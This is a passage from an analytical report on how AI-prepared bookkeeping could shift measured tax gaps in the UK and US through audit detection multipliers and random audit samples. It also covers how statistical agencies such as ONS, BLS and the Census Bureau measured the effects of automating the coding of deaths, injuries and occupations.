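Later editions have also changed the overall estimates considerably. HMRC estimated the UK tax gap for 2022–23 at 4.8% in 2024, 5.7% in 2025 and 6.6% in 2026 (HMRC, *Tax Gap 2024-25 estimated at 6.4%*, 2026). The estimate for small companies' corporation tax in the same year rose from 32.2% in the 2024 edition to 44.8% in the 2026 edition. The 2025 edition showed the overall gap generally declining after a rise around 2019–20, but the 2026 edition shows it rising.

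The overall estimate for 2022–23 thus rose by more than a third in two years. Revisions of this size could hide even a large effect of AI bookkeeping on the tax gap.

### The adjustment in the United States

The American estimate depends even more on what auditors are thought to have missed. *Tax Gap* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examines the estimates for 2014–2016. The IRS estimated from random audits that individuals underreported their income tax by $145 billion a year. Detection-controlled estimation raised this to $278 billion, so almost half of the final figure was tax that no auditor had found.

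The adjustment varied widely between parts of the tax return:

| Part of the return | Before, $ billion | After, $ billion | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole proprietors' income | 34 | 80 | 135% |
| Partnerships, S-corporations, estates and trusts | 6 | 25 | 317% |
| Tax credits | 38 | 42 | 11% |
| Deductions | 20 | 22 | 10% |
| All individual underreporting | 145 | 278 | 92% |

A sole proprietor is the only owner of an unincorporated business and is taxed on its profit, so the business's expenses belong in the first row of the table. AI bookkeeping would therefore mainly affect the parts of the estimate where the adjustment is largest.

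The choice of method also has a large effect on the estimate. The adjustment for sole proprietors is equivalent to a multiplier of about 2.35, while HMRC used 1.908 for self-employed people, based on the older American research. The two groups are not the same, but using the higher figure would have raised HMRC's gross estimate by 23%.

IRS officials told GAO they do not know whether the method makes the estimate too high or too low. The estimate is too low if all examiners miss the same thing. It could be too high if some examiners wrongly classify correct items as errors, because the method may then raise other examiners' results to match. Smaller samples, which the IRS now selects with the help of AI, may make the method harder to apply.

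The IRS says it cannot check the adjustment by auditing the same taxpayer twice. But it ran a pilot in which specialists in wealthy taxpayers and the examiners who normally do the random audits reviewed the same returns from people with incomes above $30 million. The two groups generally identified different potential problems. The adjustment does not include problems that all the regular examiners miss.

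GAO recommended that the IRS investigate why audits miss so much tax. The recommendation was still open when GAO last reported on it. In July 2025, the IRS said it was developing a new method with an outside group and planned to use it in a publication due in summer 2026.

The newest American figures are projections for 2022, which the IRS published in October 2024. The US Treasury's *Tax Gap* (2026) gives a gross gap of $696 billion, of which $539 billion is underreporting, $94 billion is tax that people reported but did not pay on time, and $63 billion comes from people who did not file on time. The IRS expects to collect $90 billion eventually, leaving a net gap of $606 billion. An update due in autumn 2025 had not appeared by mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*.

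These projections do not measure the effects of AI bookkeeping. In *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, Barry Johnson explains that they still draw on audits of returns for 2014–2016, which the IRS adjusted to reflect how people filed in 2022. Once the IRS uses newer audits, changes in bookkeeping, tax law, IRS staffing and possibly the estimation method will all affect the result at once.

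### How AI-prepared books could move the estimate

HMRC attributes about half of the UK tax gap, some £30 billion, to carelessness (35%) and error (16%). AI bookkeeping could prevent some of these losses. If it prevented a fifth of them, the gap would fall from 6.4% to about 5.8% of the tax due.

Better sorting would not fix all of these mistakes, such as cash sales that never reach the bank feed. But many mistakes already get past a professional. According to TaxWatch, 68% of businesses file their tax returns through an accountant or other agent, yet HMRC estimates that more than half of small companies' corporation tax returns under-declare tax. Software could help by flagging doubtful items, but it would increase the gap if it routinely classified private spending as business costs.

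Correcting mistakes can also raise the estimate. The IRS subtracts overstated tax from understated tax, so the measured gap grows if software finds deductions that honest taxpayers had overlooked. This effect would probably be small. In the American audits for 2014 and 2015, about 65% of sole proprietors under-reported their income, by an average of $13,500, and 7.5% over-reported it, by an average of $3,500. The over-reported income equaled only about 3% of the under-reported income.

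AI could also change how much auditors detect. The estimate is the true under-declared tax multiplied by the share that auditors find and by the multiplier, so it is correct only if the multiplier is the inverse of that share. The table shows what happens when HMRC's old multiplier of 1.376 stays fixed and the under-declared tax starts at 100.

| Effect of AI bookkeeping | True under-declared tax | Share auditors find | Tax found | Estimate |
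|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 73% | 73 | 100 |
| Prevents a fifth of the under-declared tax | 80 | 73% | 58 | 80 |
| Makes under-declared tax harder to find | 100 | 60% | 60 | 83 |
| Makes under-declared tax easier to find | 100 | 85% | 85 | 117 |
| Prevents a fifth and makes the rest easier to find | 80 | 85% | 68 | 94 |

If detection falls from 73% to 60%, an unchanged gap looks 17% smaller. The gross gap for small companies, £17.1 billion in 2024–25, would appear to shrink by £3 billion even if they paid no extra tax. The estimate would look almost the same if AI had really prevented a fifth of the losses.

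Auditors could detect fewer errors because AI makes books look more orderly. They may suspect an error when similar payments appear under different headings or when a category suddenly grows, but software that makes the same mistake every month leaves no such signs. In the law firm task from the APEX-Accounting test, two incorrect records that agreed with each other misled an AI model, and they could also mislead a human auditor.

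There is also a good case that detection would rise. A digital ledger has a date, amount and category for every transaction, so an auditor can search a whole year instead of checking a handful of receipts. When auditors find that a product misfiles a certain kind of payment, they can look for the same mistake in its other users' books. Tax authorities can use AI too. Johnson, who set up a research programme at the IRS, says it uses machine learning to develop more accurate ways to identify underreported tax.

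HMRC's series shows how better detection can look like worse compliance. If HMRC's auditors now find a larger share of under-declared tax, the multiplier should be lower for recent years than for earlier ones. Otherwise, either the earlier estimates are too low, as HMRC suspects, or the recent ones are too high. TaxWatch mentions a change to the earlier years' multiplier, which may already correct some of this error.

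No published study seems to have compared the amount of under-declared tax that auditors find in AI-prepared books with the amount they find in other books, so it is not known which effect would be stronger.

AI could change the mix of under-declared tax even if auditors remain equally good at finding each type. Suppose that 50 of the 100 in under-declared tax comes from simple errors, of which auditors find 90%, and 50 from hidden income, of which they find 55%. They find 72.5 in total, which the multiplier of 1.376 raises to about 100. If AI then reduces the tax lost to simple errors by 20, the true total falls to 80, but auditors find 54.5 and the estimate falls to 75. The estimate falls by more than the true total because the remaining under-declared tax is harder to find on average, while the multiplier stays the same.

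Tax agencies could solve this by updating the multiplier as bookkeeping changes. HMRC could convene a new panel, but its members would have to guess until they had audited enough AI-prepared books. Detection-controlled estimation would adapt automatically if the best examiners noticed the new errors and the others did not. But if every examiner missed an error, there would be no difference between their results to compare, and the estimate would omit the error.

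## Random audits as a check on AI-prepared records

Tax authorities run random audits to estimate unpaid tax, but the same audits could test the books that AI helps to prepare. An auditor can examine a randomly chosen firm's invoices, contracts and bank statements to work out what the firm should have reported. Hardly any other official process checks a firm's records against these original documents.

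### What an audit adds

Suppose a popular bookkeeping product records every customer's monthly cloud computing bill as equipment. The customers' ledgers will agree, so comparing them won't reveal the error. If one firm's bookkeeper overrides the software and records the bill correctly, a rule that flags unusual firms will flag that one. Comparing two vendors' customers helps only if the products make different mistakes, and language models from different companies often make the same ones. An auditor who reads the contract can see that the bill is a running cost, even if every ledger shows it as equipment.

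The audits have to be random. Tax authorities choose most audits by risk, often because something about the return looks odd, and a mistake that thousands of firms make in the same way does not look odd. HMRC distinguishes the tax it misses in cases it never audits from the tax it misses in those it does. Random selection solves only the first problem, so tax authorities also need multipliers to adjust for what auditors miss.

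Neidle notes that HMRC had to raise its projections for all five years from 2018–19 to 2022–23 when the random audit results came in. Better auditing may explain part of the increase, but HMRC could not have detected the increase from its projections alone.

The auditor also needs to reach an answer independently of the software. Someone who sees "equipment" already filled in may accept it, as junior accountants in Choi and Xie's study tended to do. Ideally, the auditor would look at the invoice and choose a category before seeing the ledger.

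Finally, someone has to record which software prepared the books. HMRC's compliance officers record the results of its random audits, but no tax authority seems to publish such results by software product. HMRC can presumably tell which product sent a return, since it plans to analyse error patterns across products. But that may not identify the bookkeeping software, because a firm can keep its books in one product while its accountant files the return with another. A useful record would include the bookkeeping product and version, whether automatic categorisation was on, and whether anyone reviewed the suggestions. An auditor could ask the firm for most of this.

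### How many audits it would take

The standard error of an error rate p among n randomly audited returns is:

√(p(1 − p)/n)

In HMRC's 337 audits of small companies, the error rate was 55%, with a standard error of 2.7 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, so the true rate probably lies between 50% and 60%.

Comparing companies that used AI with those that didn't is harder. If half of the 337 companies used AI, the difference between the two groups' error rates would have a standard error of 5.4 percentage points. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a difference, which requires the true difference to be about 2.8 times its standard error, or about 15 percentage points here.

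| Random audits | Share of firms using AI | Smallest difference found reliably |
|---|---|---|
| 337 | one in ten | 25 points |
| 337 | half | 15 points |
| 1,000 | half | 9 points |
| 3,100 | half | 5 points |

If AI bookkeeping prevented errors in a fifth of the returns that would otherwise contain one, the error rate would fall from 55% to 44%. HMRC's sample would have only about an even chance of detecting this major improvement. TaxWatch reports that the sample is already too small for HMRC to divide the small-business tax gap into carelessness, error and evasion. Dividing it by software product would be harder still, because there are many more products than causes.

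Estimates of under-reported tax are less certain than estimates of error rates, because a few large cases can dominate the average. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used past IRS random audits to simulate different ways of choosing which returns to audit. With 600 random audits a year, the estimated average amount of under-reported tax had a standard deviation of about 15%, which implies a 95% margin of error of nearly ±30%.

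If random audits found a clear difference in error rates between firms that use AI and firms that don't, this would not prove that AI caused it, because firms choose their own software. Tax Adviser's *The Tax Gap* reports that HMRC's random audits for 2021–22 found errors in 53% of small companies' returns and 43% of self-employed people's business returns. Suppose 80% of AI users were small companies and 80% of the other firms were self-employed people. AI users would then have an error rate of 51% and the others 45%, even if the software had no effect.

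An analyst could allow for this difference by comparing companies only with companies. But careful owners may also choose different software from careless ones, and the analyst couldn't adjust for that because tax returns don't show how careful an owner is. A vendor could avoid the problem by switching on automatic categorisation for a random half of its new customers. Auditors would then have to examine about 3,100 of those customers to detect a 5-point difference.

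### Correcting a total with a small sample of rechecks

Statisticians can learn more from a small sample of checks by combining it with the machine-sorted records. In the earlier example, AI files 10.8% of all purchases as capital. Suppose experts recheck 1,000 purchases chosen at random and find that the software filed 18 running costs as capital and 10 capital purchases as running costs. The software therefore counted 8 too many capital purchases in the sample, or 0.8 percentage points. Subtracting this from 10.8% gives a corrected share of 10.0%.

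Survey statisticians call this double sampling, because a large sample, or here the whole set of records, has a cheap measurement and a smaller one has an accurate measurement too. The general formula is:

corrected share = machine share in all records − average of (machine label − expert label) in the checked sample

Each purchase is labelled 1 if it is capital and 0 if it is a running cost. The corrected share has a standard error of about 0.53 percentage points. If the experts used only their own 1,000 labels, the standard error would be 0.95 points, and they would have to check about 3,200 purchases to reduce it to 0.53. Double sampling is more precise because the experts use the sample only to estimate the software's mistakes, which affect 28 purchases in 1,000.

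Prediction-powered inference, a recent form of the method, extends the same correction from averages to regression results and other statistics. It does not assume that the model is accurate, and a poor model only makes the result less precise. In one refinement, the statistician multiplies the machine labels by a factor that depends on how closely they follow the experts' labels. The best factor in this example is about 0.82, which reduces the standard error to 0.50 points. For a useless classifier, the factor would be close to zero and the result would depend almost entirely on the experts' labels.

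But a correction based on too few rechecks can make the total less accurate. The AI's uncorrected total is off by 0.8 points, and with fewer than about 440 rechecks, the random error in the correction would typically be larger than that. Even with 1,000 rechecks, the 95% margin of error for the measured excess would be about one point, so the experts could not be sure that the software overstated capital at all. They would need about 3,400 rechecks to detect an excess of 0.8 points reliably, and a new sample whenever the software or firms' purchases changed.

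### Checking entries or auditing whole firms

Rechecking ledger entries is much cheaper than auditing firms. If an accountant needs ten minutes to find an invoice and choose a category, 1,000 rechecks take about 170 hours, or roughly a month's work. Henderson and colleagues describe a random audit in the IRS research programme as a nearly line-by-line examination of a tax return. In their simulation, 53% of the randomly chosen audits changed the tax by less than $200, so they took up staff time and troubled taxpayers who had done almost nothing wrong.

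Ledger checks cannot find cash sales that nobody entered, and often cannot separate private shopping from business purchases. An auditor can ask the owner, compare the firm's recorded sales with its stock and look at other bank accounts. Ledger checks would address much of the problem for GDP and productivity, where the main worry is misfiled purchases, but less of it for the tax gap, where hidden income matters so much.

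The two could also be combined. Suppose that HMRC rechecked 30 randomly chosen purchases in the firm's ledger during each of its 337 random audits, or 10,110 purchases in total. Purchases in the same firm tend to have similar errors, so rechecking them gives less information than rechecking purchases from different firms. If the correlation between errors within a firm were 0.05, the 10,110 rechecks would give as much information as about 4,100 independent ones. The standard error of the measured excess would be 0.26 points for all firms, or 0.37 for AI users if they made up half of the firms. The 337 audits could detect only a 15-point difference in error rates, but with the rechecks they would have a fair chance of revealing an excess of 0.8 points in recorded capital.

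Audit results take years to arrive, however, and by then a software company may have replaced its model several times. A statistical agency that wanted to correct current figures would need to check ledgers within months.

Auditors who use AI themselves could weaken the check. If an auditor's tool repeated half of the bookkeeping software's mistakes in each direction, the auditor would find 9 running costs wrongly filed as capital and 5 capital purchases wrongly filed as running costs in the 1,000 rechecks. The corrected share would then be 10.4% instead of 10.0%. With fewer mistakes found, the apparent standard error would also fall from 0.53 to 0.37 points, making the wrong estimate look more precise.

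At the IRS, this seems to be more a future risk than a present problem. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts 43 IRS uses of AI for tax compliance and fraud detection in June 2025, 18 of them in operation. Most produce a risk score or recommend a case for audit or investigation, but an official decides whether to pursue it, and people still judge the entries.

### Smaller samples and fewer auditors

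Random audits are becoming a weaker benchmark as AI bookkeeping spreads. The IRS has cut its research sample of individual tax returns, which include those of sole proprietors, because of declining resources. GAO gives these approximate numbers:

| Tax year | Returns in the sample | Method of selection |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 45,000 | Traditional |
| 2006 | 12,800 | Traditional |
| 2015 | 14,200 | Traditional |
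| 2016 | 3,400 | Traditional, reduced |
| 2017 and 2018 | 4,000 a year | Traditional, redesigned |
| 2019 | 8,000 | Half traditional, half AI |
| 2020 | 1,500 | AI |
| 2021 | 4,000 | AI |

If all of these were simple random samples, the margin of error for 2020 would be about three times as wide as for 2015. Estimates for small groups lose the most precision. The sample used to include more than 2,500 returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, but the redesigned one has fewer than 500 a year.

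IRS officials told GAO that they were exploring ways to combine data from ordinary audits with data from random ones. The extra data might reveal new problems sooner. However, the IRS selects returns for ordinary audits because it expects to find errors in them, so statisticians would have to model how those returns differ from the rest. A model based on older audits could miss a new kind of mistake that AI bookkeeping had introduced.

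HMRC has also cut its samples. In response, it introduced rolling averages, which apply from 2022–23 to small businesses that file self-assessment returns and from 2024–25 to small employers' payroll taxes. It is expanding random audits in one area, customs duty, with a pilot.

The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026) cites the Treasury's inspector general for tax, who found that the IRS also lost about 27% of its examination and collection staff between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years. The agency started about 30% fewer audits of individuals in 2025, and its division for small businesses and self-employed people paused new audits from March to September of that year. That division's examiners also carry out the random research audits, which therefore compete with other audits for the same staff.

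The IRS research unit that produces the tax gap estimates has also shrunk. According to GAO, it lost 63 employees who had worked on AI at least part of the time, about a tenth of its staff. IRS officials warned that fewer audits would also leave too little data to retrain their models when taxpayers' behaviour changes. A shift to AI bookkeeping could be such a change.

An unpublished benchmark is also of little use to outsiders. Bell (2026), in *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount*, relays a New York Times report that the Trump administration has delayed the annual tax gap estimate. IRS head Frank Bisignano wants to focus on what he calls the "addressable tax gap". Johnson considers a review of the method reasonable but argues that it should not delay scheduled updates, which would provide a baseline for judging later changes.

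### Using AI to choose the audits

The IRS now uses AI to decide which returns go into its research sample. A model scores every return by its predicted risk of non-compliance and the amount of tax at stake, and the IRS draws two samples. For the first, of about 1,500 returns, it groups returns by how much they might reveal about new or rarely seen types of non-compliance and picks at random within each group, so every return has a chance of selection. The second, of about 2,500, consists of returns more likely to lead to a large change in tax.

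The first sample could be useful for studying AI-prepared books because it is designed to find unfamiliar errors. The second, used alone, would exaggerate non-compliance because it over-represents returns with large expected errors.

Statisticians can still get an unbiased estimate from a sample that over-represents some returns if they know each return's chance of selection and weight each audited return by one divided by that chance. Suppose 100 of 1,000 returns are risky, with £2,000 of under-declared tax each, and the other 900 have £200 each. The true average is £380. The tax authority audits 50 of the risky returns, each with a one in two chance of selection, and 50 of the others, each with a one in 18 chance. The simple average of the audits is £1,100. Counting each audited risky return twice and each of the other audited returns 18 times gives a total of £380,000 for the 1,000 returns,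 or £380 each.

The method fails if some returns have no chance of selection, because no audited return can represent them. Large weights also make the estimate volatile. If one of the audited ordinary returns had £10,000 of under-declared tax instead of £200, the estimated average would rise from £380 to about £556.

Henderson and colleagues, several of whom worked at the IRS, tested this approach on research audits for 2006 to 2014. In each simulated year, an algorithm chose 600 returns from more than 10,000. Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, sorts returns into groups by predicted risk, favours the riskier groups and picks at random within each group, so every return's chance of selection is known. They compared it with purely random selection and with methods that mostly pick the returns with the highest predicted under-reporting, then use a model to estimate the average across all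 returns.

| Method of choosing audits | Under-reported tax found | Bias of the estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% |
| Highest predicted amounts | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Highest predicted amounts plus some random choices | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% |

Adaptive Bin Sampling found more than three times as much tax as random selection without significant bias. But its estimates varied more, so it would need roughly 2.8 times as many audits to be as precise as the random sample. In theory the random method has no bias either, and the 1.5% bias it showed comes from the limited number of simulations. Always choosing the highest predicted amounts gave more stable estimates, but they were biased by 16%. Adding some random choices reduced the bias to 6%.

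The stable but biased estimates are the most dangerous for someone checking AI-prepared books because they would look reliable from year to year, and a model trained on old audits might have no examples of the errors that new software makes. The simulation also treats the auditors' findings as the truth, so knowing the selection probabilities cannot correct for errors that auditors miss.

Correct weights depend on good records of how the sample was selected. In its 2024 report, GAO found that IRS documents did not explain how the agency had set the risk levels used to group returns, how to split the data before running the models, or how and when to update them. Some documents were drafts, and one contradicted others. The IRS had also stopped using the traditional method after the 2019 sample, before evaluating the new one. A statistician might have been unable to reconstruct later why a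 return was in the sample.

GAO has since closed its recommendations on documenting the risk levels, the technical specifications and the update process, after the IRS completed the work between October 2024 and August 2025. Two other recommendations remain partly open. In May 2025, IRS officials said that competing priorities had led them to pause work on a process for validating the models. The IRS has also written a plan to evaluate the new sampling method, but GAO is waiting for it to document one more part of the evaluation.

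### Links between audits and the national accounts

Audit results are not always an independent check on other official statistics, because some of those statistics already use them. In the United States, BEA's audit-based correction for under-reporting matters most for income that employers, banks and other third parties do not report. Johnson puts the net misreporting rate for income with little or no such reporting, including some sole proprietors' income, at about 55%. At that rate, people report about $45 of every $100 they should, so a statistician who starts from tax returns would have to add about $55, more than the reported amount.

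If AI-prepared books made under-reporting harder to detect, the estimated under-reporting rate might fall from 55% to 50%. The same $45 of reported income would then imply a true income of $90 instead of $100. Recorded national income would fall even though nobody had earned less, but by a much smaller percentage, because third parties report most wages and many other kinds of income.

Britain also does the reverse, using consumer spending data from the national accounts to estimate its VAT gap. The system would be circular in a country that did this and used audits to correct its accounts. If auditors there began to miss more hidden business income, the correction for under-reporting would shrink and recorded income would fall. When statisticians reconciled income with spending, they might lower their estimates of consumer spending and of the VAT due. The estimated gaps for both income tax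 and VAT would then fall. An analyst could take their agreement as evidence that compliance had improved, when the cause was that auditors were finding less.

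## Official series that moved from human to automatic coding

Statistical agencies have measured how automation changes their own data, but no tax authority has published a similar measurement of how AI bookkeeping changes firms' records. Many official statistics begin as text, such as a doctor's entry on a death certificate or a worker's description of a job. Agencies give each text a code from a fixed list, much as a bookkeeper assigns a payment to a category. Clerks used to do all of this coding by hand, but in several series software now does most of it.

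In *Machine Learning in Official Statistics*, Beck, Dumpert and Feuerhake (2018) counted 136 machine-learning projects at statistical agencies around the world, 21 of which were already in regular use. Classification was the most common purpose.

### Causes of death in England and Wales

The best-measured example is the coding of causes of death. ONS uses software that converts each condition on the death certificate into a code from the International Classification of Diseases, then applies World Health Organization (WHO) rules to choose one as the underlying cause. Trained staff code the certificates that the software cannot finish.

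On 1 January 2014, ONS replaced its American software with a package called IRIS. To measure the effect, it used IRIS to recode 38,718 deaths from 2012 that it had already coded with the old software, a method it calls dual coding (ONS, *Impact of the Implementation of IRIS Software for ICD-10 Cause of Death*, 2014). It did the same with 42,413 deaths from 2017 before moving to IRIS's successor, MUSE, in January 2020. More than 95% of deaths stayed in the same chapter, or broad group of causes, in the first study and, according to ONS, more than 98% did in the second.

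Both studies compare one rule-based program with another, not people with AI, and each new program also came with revised WHO rules. They therefore provide little evidence of how accurate AI is, but they do measure how much published totals can change when the coding instructions change for every record at once.

| Chapter | Change with IRIS, 2014 | Change with MUSE, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Infections | +4.9% | −19.8% |
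| Cancers and other tumours | +0.3% | +0.5% |
| Endocrine diseases, including diabetes | +5.7% | −0.1%* |
| Mental disorders, including dementia | +7.0% | −0.8% |
| Nervous system | +0.4%* | +5.8% |
| Circulatory system | −0.7% | −0.8% |
| Respiratory system | −2.5% | −0.6%* |
| Digestive system | −2.2% | +3.2% |
| Musculoskeletal system | −13.1% | +2.9%* |

*Not statistically significant.

Much of the 7.0% rise in mental disorders came from a change to a single index entry. The old software gave "chest infection" a code that does not count as a consequence of dementia under the coding rules, so if a certificate mentioned both, the infection became the underlying cause. The new software gives chest infections a code that does count as a consequence, so dementia becomes the underlying cause.

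ONS could tell that the rise was not real. The share of certificates that mentioned dementia anywhere was the same with both programs, so only the choice of underlying cause had changed.

Successive updates can also push a series in opposite directions. Deaths attributed to infections rose in 2014 because the new rules counted more sepsis deaths as infections, then fell in 2020 because later rules attributed more sepsis deaths to the illness that came before the sepsis. Infections accounted for only 1% of the deaths in the 2017 sample, so a net loss of 85 deaths reduced the chapter's total by a fifth.

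The 2017 sample also gives a rough idea of how much such changes cancel out. Fewer than 850 deaths moved to a different chapter, and the chapters that grew had a combined net gain of 293, so at least a third of the moves did not cancel out.

ONS tells people who study trends to adjust the older figures with comparability ratios. For infections, the ratio is 345 deaths under the new software divided by 430 under the old, or 0.8. If an earlier year had 1,000 infection deaths, the comparable figure is 800. However, ONS's written definition inverts the ratio, giving it as old divided by new. Someone who followed the definition instead of the table would raise the 1,000 to 1,250.

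The ratios have limits even when people use them correctly. They describe deaths in 2017, and the mix of conditions on certificates may have been different ten years earlier. ONS also warns that its sample was too small to measure the effect on uncommon causes, such as skin diseases.

ONS changed to a newer version of MUSE in January 2022. It recoded the same 42,413 deaths to compare several versions of the software (ONS, 2022).

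Automation is still incomplete. In a test on 3,844 records, MUSE coded 80.4% without human help, up from 76.7% with IRIS. Staff always code stillbirths, deaths in the first 28 days of life and deaths investigated at a coroner's inquest.

### Workplace injuries in the United States

BLS's injury statistics allow a more direct comparison between people and machine learning. Every year, employers send BLS short descriptions of injuries, such as "a nurse strained her back catching a patient who slipped". BLS gives each case up to six codes, including codes for the worker's occupation, the nature of the injury, the event that caused it and the part of the body affected.

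Staff assigned all the codes until the 2014 survey, when software took over about a quarter of the occupation codes. BLS then gradually automated the other codes. BLS's *Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* reports that software assigned about 85% of all codes by 2019 and about 92% in 2021 and 2022.

*Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure 2017) describes how BLS compared the accuracy of its software with that of its own staff. BLS drew 1,000 cases at random from the 2011 survey and hid their original codes. Three experts in different regions recoded each case, and experts in the national office settled the disagreements. BLS treated the resulting codes as correct and compared both the software's codes and the original human codes with them.

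The human codes had already been through automatic checks and two levels of review, but the computer still did better on every task. These are the results given by Measure, in *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*:

| Code | People correct | Computer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68.3% | 74.3% |
| Nature of injury | 82.0% | 88.2% |
| Part of body | 84.6% | 87.4% |
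| Event | 52.2% | 61.7% |
| Source of injury | 62.7% | 65.8% |

A later neural network made an estimated 39% fewer errors than the human process, even though it was trained on about 1.2 million cases that people had coded or reviewed. This is probably because coders' inconsistent mistakes partly average out over so many examples. The model would still learn mistakes that most coders share.

Some of the remaining errors come from ambiguous descriptions. When two BLS experts coded the same case, they agreed only 70.4% of the time on average. For instance, one worker's job title was "firefighter/paramedic", which the classification treats as two occupations. Oh (2024), in *OSS in the Federal Statistical System*, adds that coding was inconsistent between regions. A single model codes the same description the same way everywhere, which should make comparisons between states fairer even where the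 codes are wrong.

High accuracy is again a poor guide to performance on rare categories. The neural network assigned the right code for an injury's secondary source, such as ice that contributed to a fall, 85.0% of the time. But most injuries have no secondary source, so a program could score well by usually assigning "none". When Measure gave every code equal weight, however rare, the network's average F1 score was only 0.26, though this was still better than the human process's 0.18.

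The software estimates how likely each of its codes is to be right, and staff still code the cases where that probability is too low. To set the cut-off, BLS tried every threshold from 0 to 100% on the 1,000 test cases and looked for the one that gave the best mix of human and machine codes. It also holds back a sample of cases to keep reassessing the software. In its handbook of methods, BLS also instructs staff to review all the automatic codes.

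In 2023 BLS adopted a new injury classification, and the share of codes that software assigned fell from 92% to 81%. The software had few examples coded under the new system to learn from, a problem Measure had anticipated in 2017. As staff supplied more examples, the share rose to 84% during collection of the 2024 survey.

Measure's tests show that machine coding can be more accurate than human coding. Unlike the ONS studies of deaths, they do not give the net number of injuries that automation moved into or out of each category.

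### Industries, occupations and products

The US Census Bureau has gone furthest in using a language model for economic classification. Its American Community Survey asks people to describe in their own words what they do and what kind of business employs them, and the Bureau codes more than two million such responses a year. Clerks reviewed every response until 2012, when an automatic coder that used a dictionary of phrases took over some of the work. Since late 2025, the Bureau has used a version of Llama, Meta's openly available language model (Beckhusen, Laughlin and colleagues, 2026, *From Legacy Autocoders to Large Language Models*).

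The model learned from responses that clerks had coded in 2024. It predicts industry and occupation together, so the word "hospital" in the employer's name helps it code the occupation. It can choose only codes on the official lists. The Bureau accepts a code if the model gives it a probability of at least 0.82, which leads to an error rate of about 6%, the highest the Bureau allows its clerks.

| | Old automatic coder | Language model |
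|---|---|---|
| Industry coded automatically | 54% | 70% |
| Occupation coded automatically | 43% | 68% |
| Both coded automatically | 28% | 52% |

If either code falls below the threshold, clerks assign both. Their workload therefore depends on the figure in the last row, and it fell by about 500,000 cases a year.

A language model has replaced people in coding these 500,000 cases. If the 6% error rate holds for them, about 30,000 have a wrong code, or roughly 1.5% of all responses. Clerks might have made as many mistakes, in which case the published totals change only if the model's mistakes affect different codes.

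The size of any such change is unknown. Beckhusen and colleagues chart the distribution of codes from the old and new programs but do not give the numbers. Even the numbers would not settle the question, because the new model codes many cases that the old program left to clerks. The first published estimates to include codes assigned by the model may be late. Insights Association's *IA Raises Concerns About Indefinite Delay of ACS Data* (2026) reports that, as of early September, the Bureau had delayed the survey's one-year estimates indefinitely.

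An earlier change in the same survey did distort a published figure. The Census Bureau's *Changes in the Occupation Estimates of Office and Administrative Support Workers* (2025) warns that the 2024 estimate for "Office and Administrative Support Workers, All Other" is too high. A planned change in coding procedures had unexpectedly put responses that belonged in several other categories into this leftover one. The Bureau found the cause by comparing people's written answers from 2023 and 2024. It corrected the procedures, but the problem continued into the first months of 2025.

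The Bureau does not attribute this error to AI, and the language model was not yet in use. However, the Bureau trained the model on codes from 2024, and the model could have learned the error if the clerks' codes for that year contained it. Extra training on cases from 2023 and on "problematic" cases may have prevented this.

Other agencies report very different accuracy, partly because they use their software differently. Spain's industry coder, CodIA, was right in 63% of about 1,000 expert-checked cases when it had to give a single code for every description, according to *Streamlining business functions in official statistical production with Machine Learning* (2025). The American model reaches an error rate of 6% by leaving the harder cases to clerks, so the two results are not comparable. In Zambia, Rossow, Edison and colleagues found that language models could substantially improve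 on the industry and occupation codes that survey staff assign (*Transforming Zambia's Labour Force Survey using artificial intelligence*, 2025).

Of these tasks, product coding is the most similar to sorting a firm's purchases. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) summarises a 2020 ONS test that sorted clothing sold online into 85 categories. With the best of five older machine-learning methods, an average of about 79% of the items placed in each category belonged there. Human labellers were consistent 88.8% of the time. A language model in a 2025 study reached 94.6% accuracy on consumer electronics. The paper also cites a comparison of seven algorithms for coding occupations, which found that the quality of the data and of the original human coding mattered more than the choice of algorithm. On that evidence, clearer descriptions of bank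 transactions might improve bookkeeping software more than a better model would.

### What is lost when firms do the sorting

ONS, BLS and the Census Bureau all held the original text, chose when to switch and could run old records through new software. An agency that relies on firms' books has neither the original text nor control over when the switch happens, and it can run old records through new software only with the software companies' help.

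If doctors had sent ONS only the underlying cause of each death, chosen by software in their surgeries, ONS would have seen dementia deaths rise by 7% and respiratory deaths fall after the 2014 update. It could not have checked how many certificates mentioned dementia, so it might have looked for a medical explanation. HMRC has the same problem when it receives a firm's quarterly expense totals without the bank transactions behind them.

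ONS also switched the whole country on a single day, so one ratio per chapter is enough to connect the old series with the new one. If surgeries had switched at different times, as firms do when they adopt AI bookkeeping, the 20% drop in recorded infections would have been spread over several years. With 30% of deaths coded by the new software in the first year, 60% in the second and all of them in the third, recorded infections would have fallen by 6%, 6% and 9%. This would have looked like real progress, and to correct it ONS would have needed to know how many deaths each version had coded in each year.

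A software company can recover old records more easily because it still has last year's bank transactions. It could run each new model on them and publish something like a comparability ratio for each category.

Such a test would miss the corrections that owners make to the software's suggestions. ONS had a similar but smaller problem in 2014, when staff doing the dual coding lacked an on-screen tool they normally used. ONS expected little effect on the results because the software coded most deaths by itself. In bookkeeping, the effect could be larger for firms whose owners often correct the software, and close to zero for firms whose owners accept every suggestion.

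The agencies also had trained staff to code the cases the software was unsure about. When BLS changed its classification, the software coded fewer cases and staff coded more. If HMRC changed its expense categories, bookkeeping software would also have few examples to learn from, but a self-employed designer has no trained coders. The software might keep suggesting a category for every payment, and a designer who did not understand the new categories would have little reason to reject its suggestions.

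## Official figures moved by changes in surveys, price collection and supplied data

When ONS tested new software for coding causes of death, it could run the old and new programs on the same certificates. An agency that changes its survey questions or how it collects prices usually can't make that comparison, because the new method would have produced different answers and prices. It has to estimate the effect of the change another way, and sometimes it gets the estimate wrong.

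### The American unemployment survey

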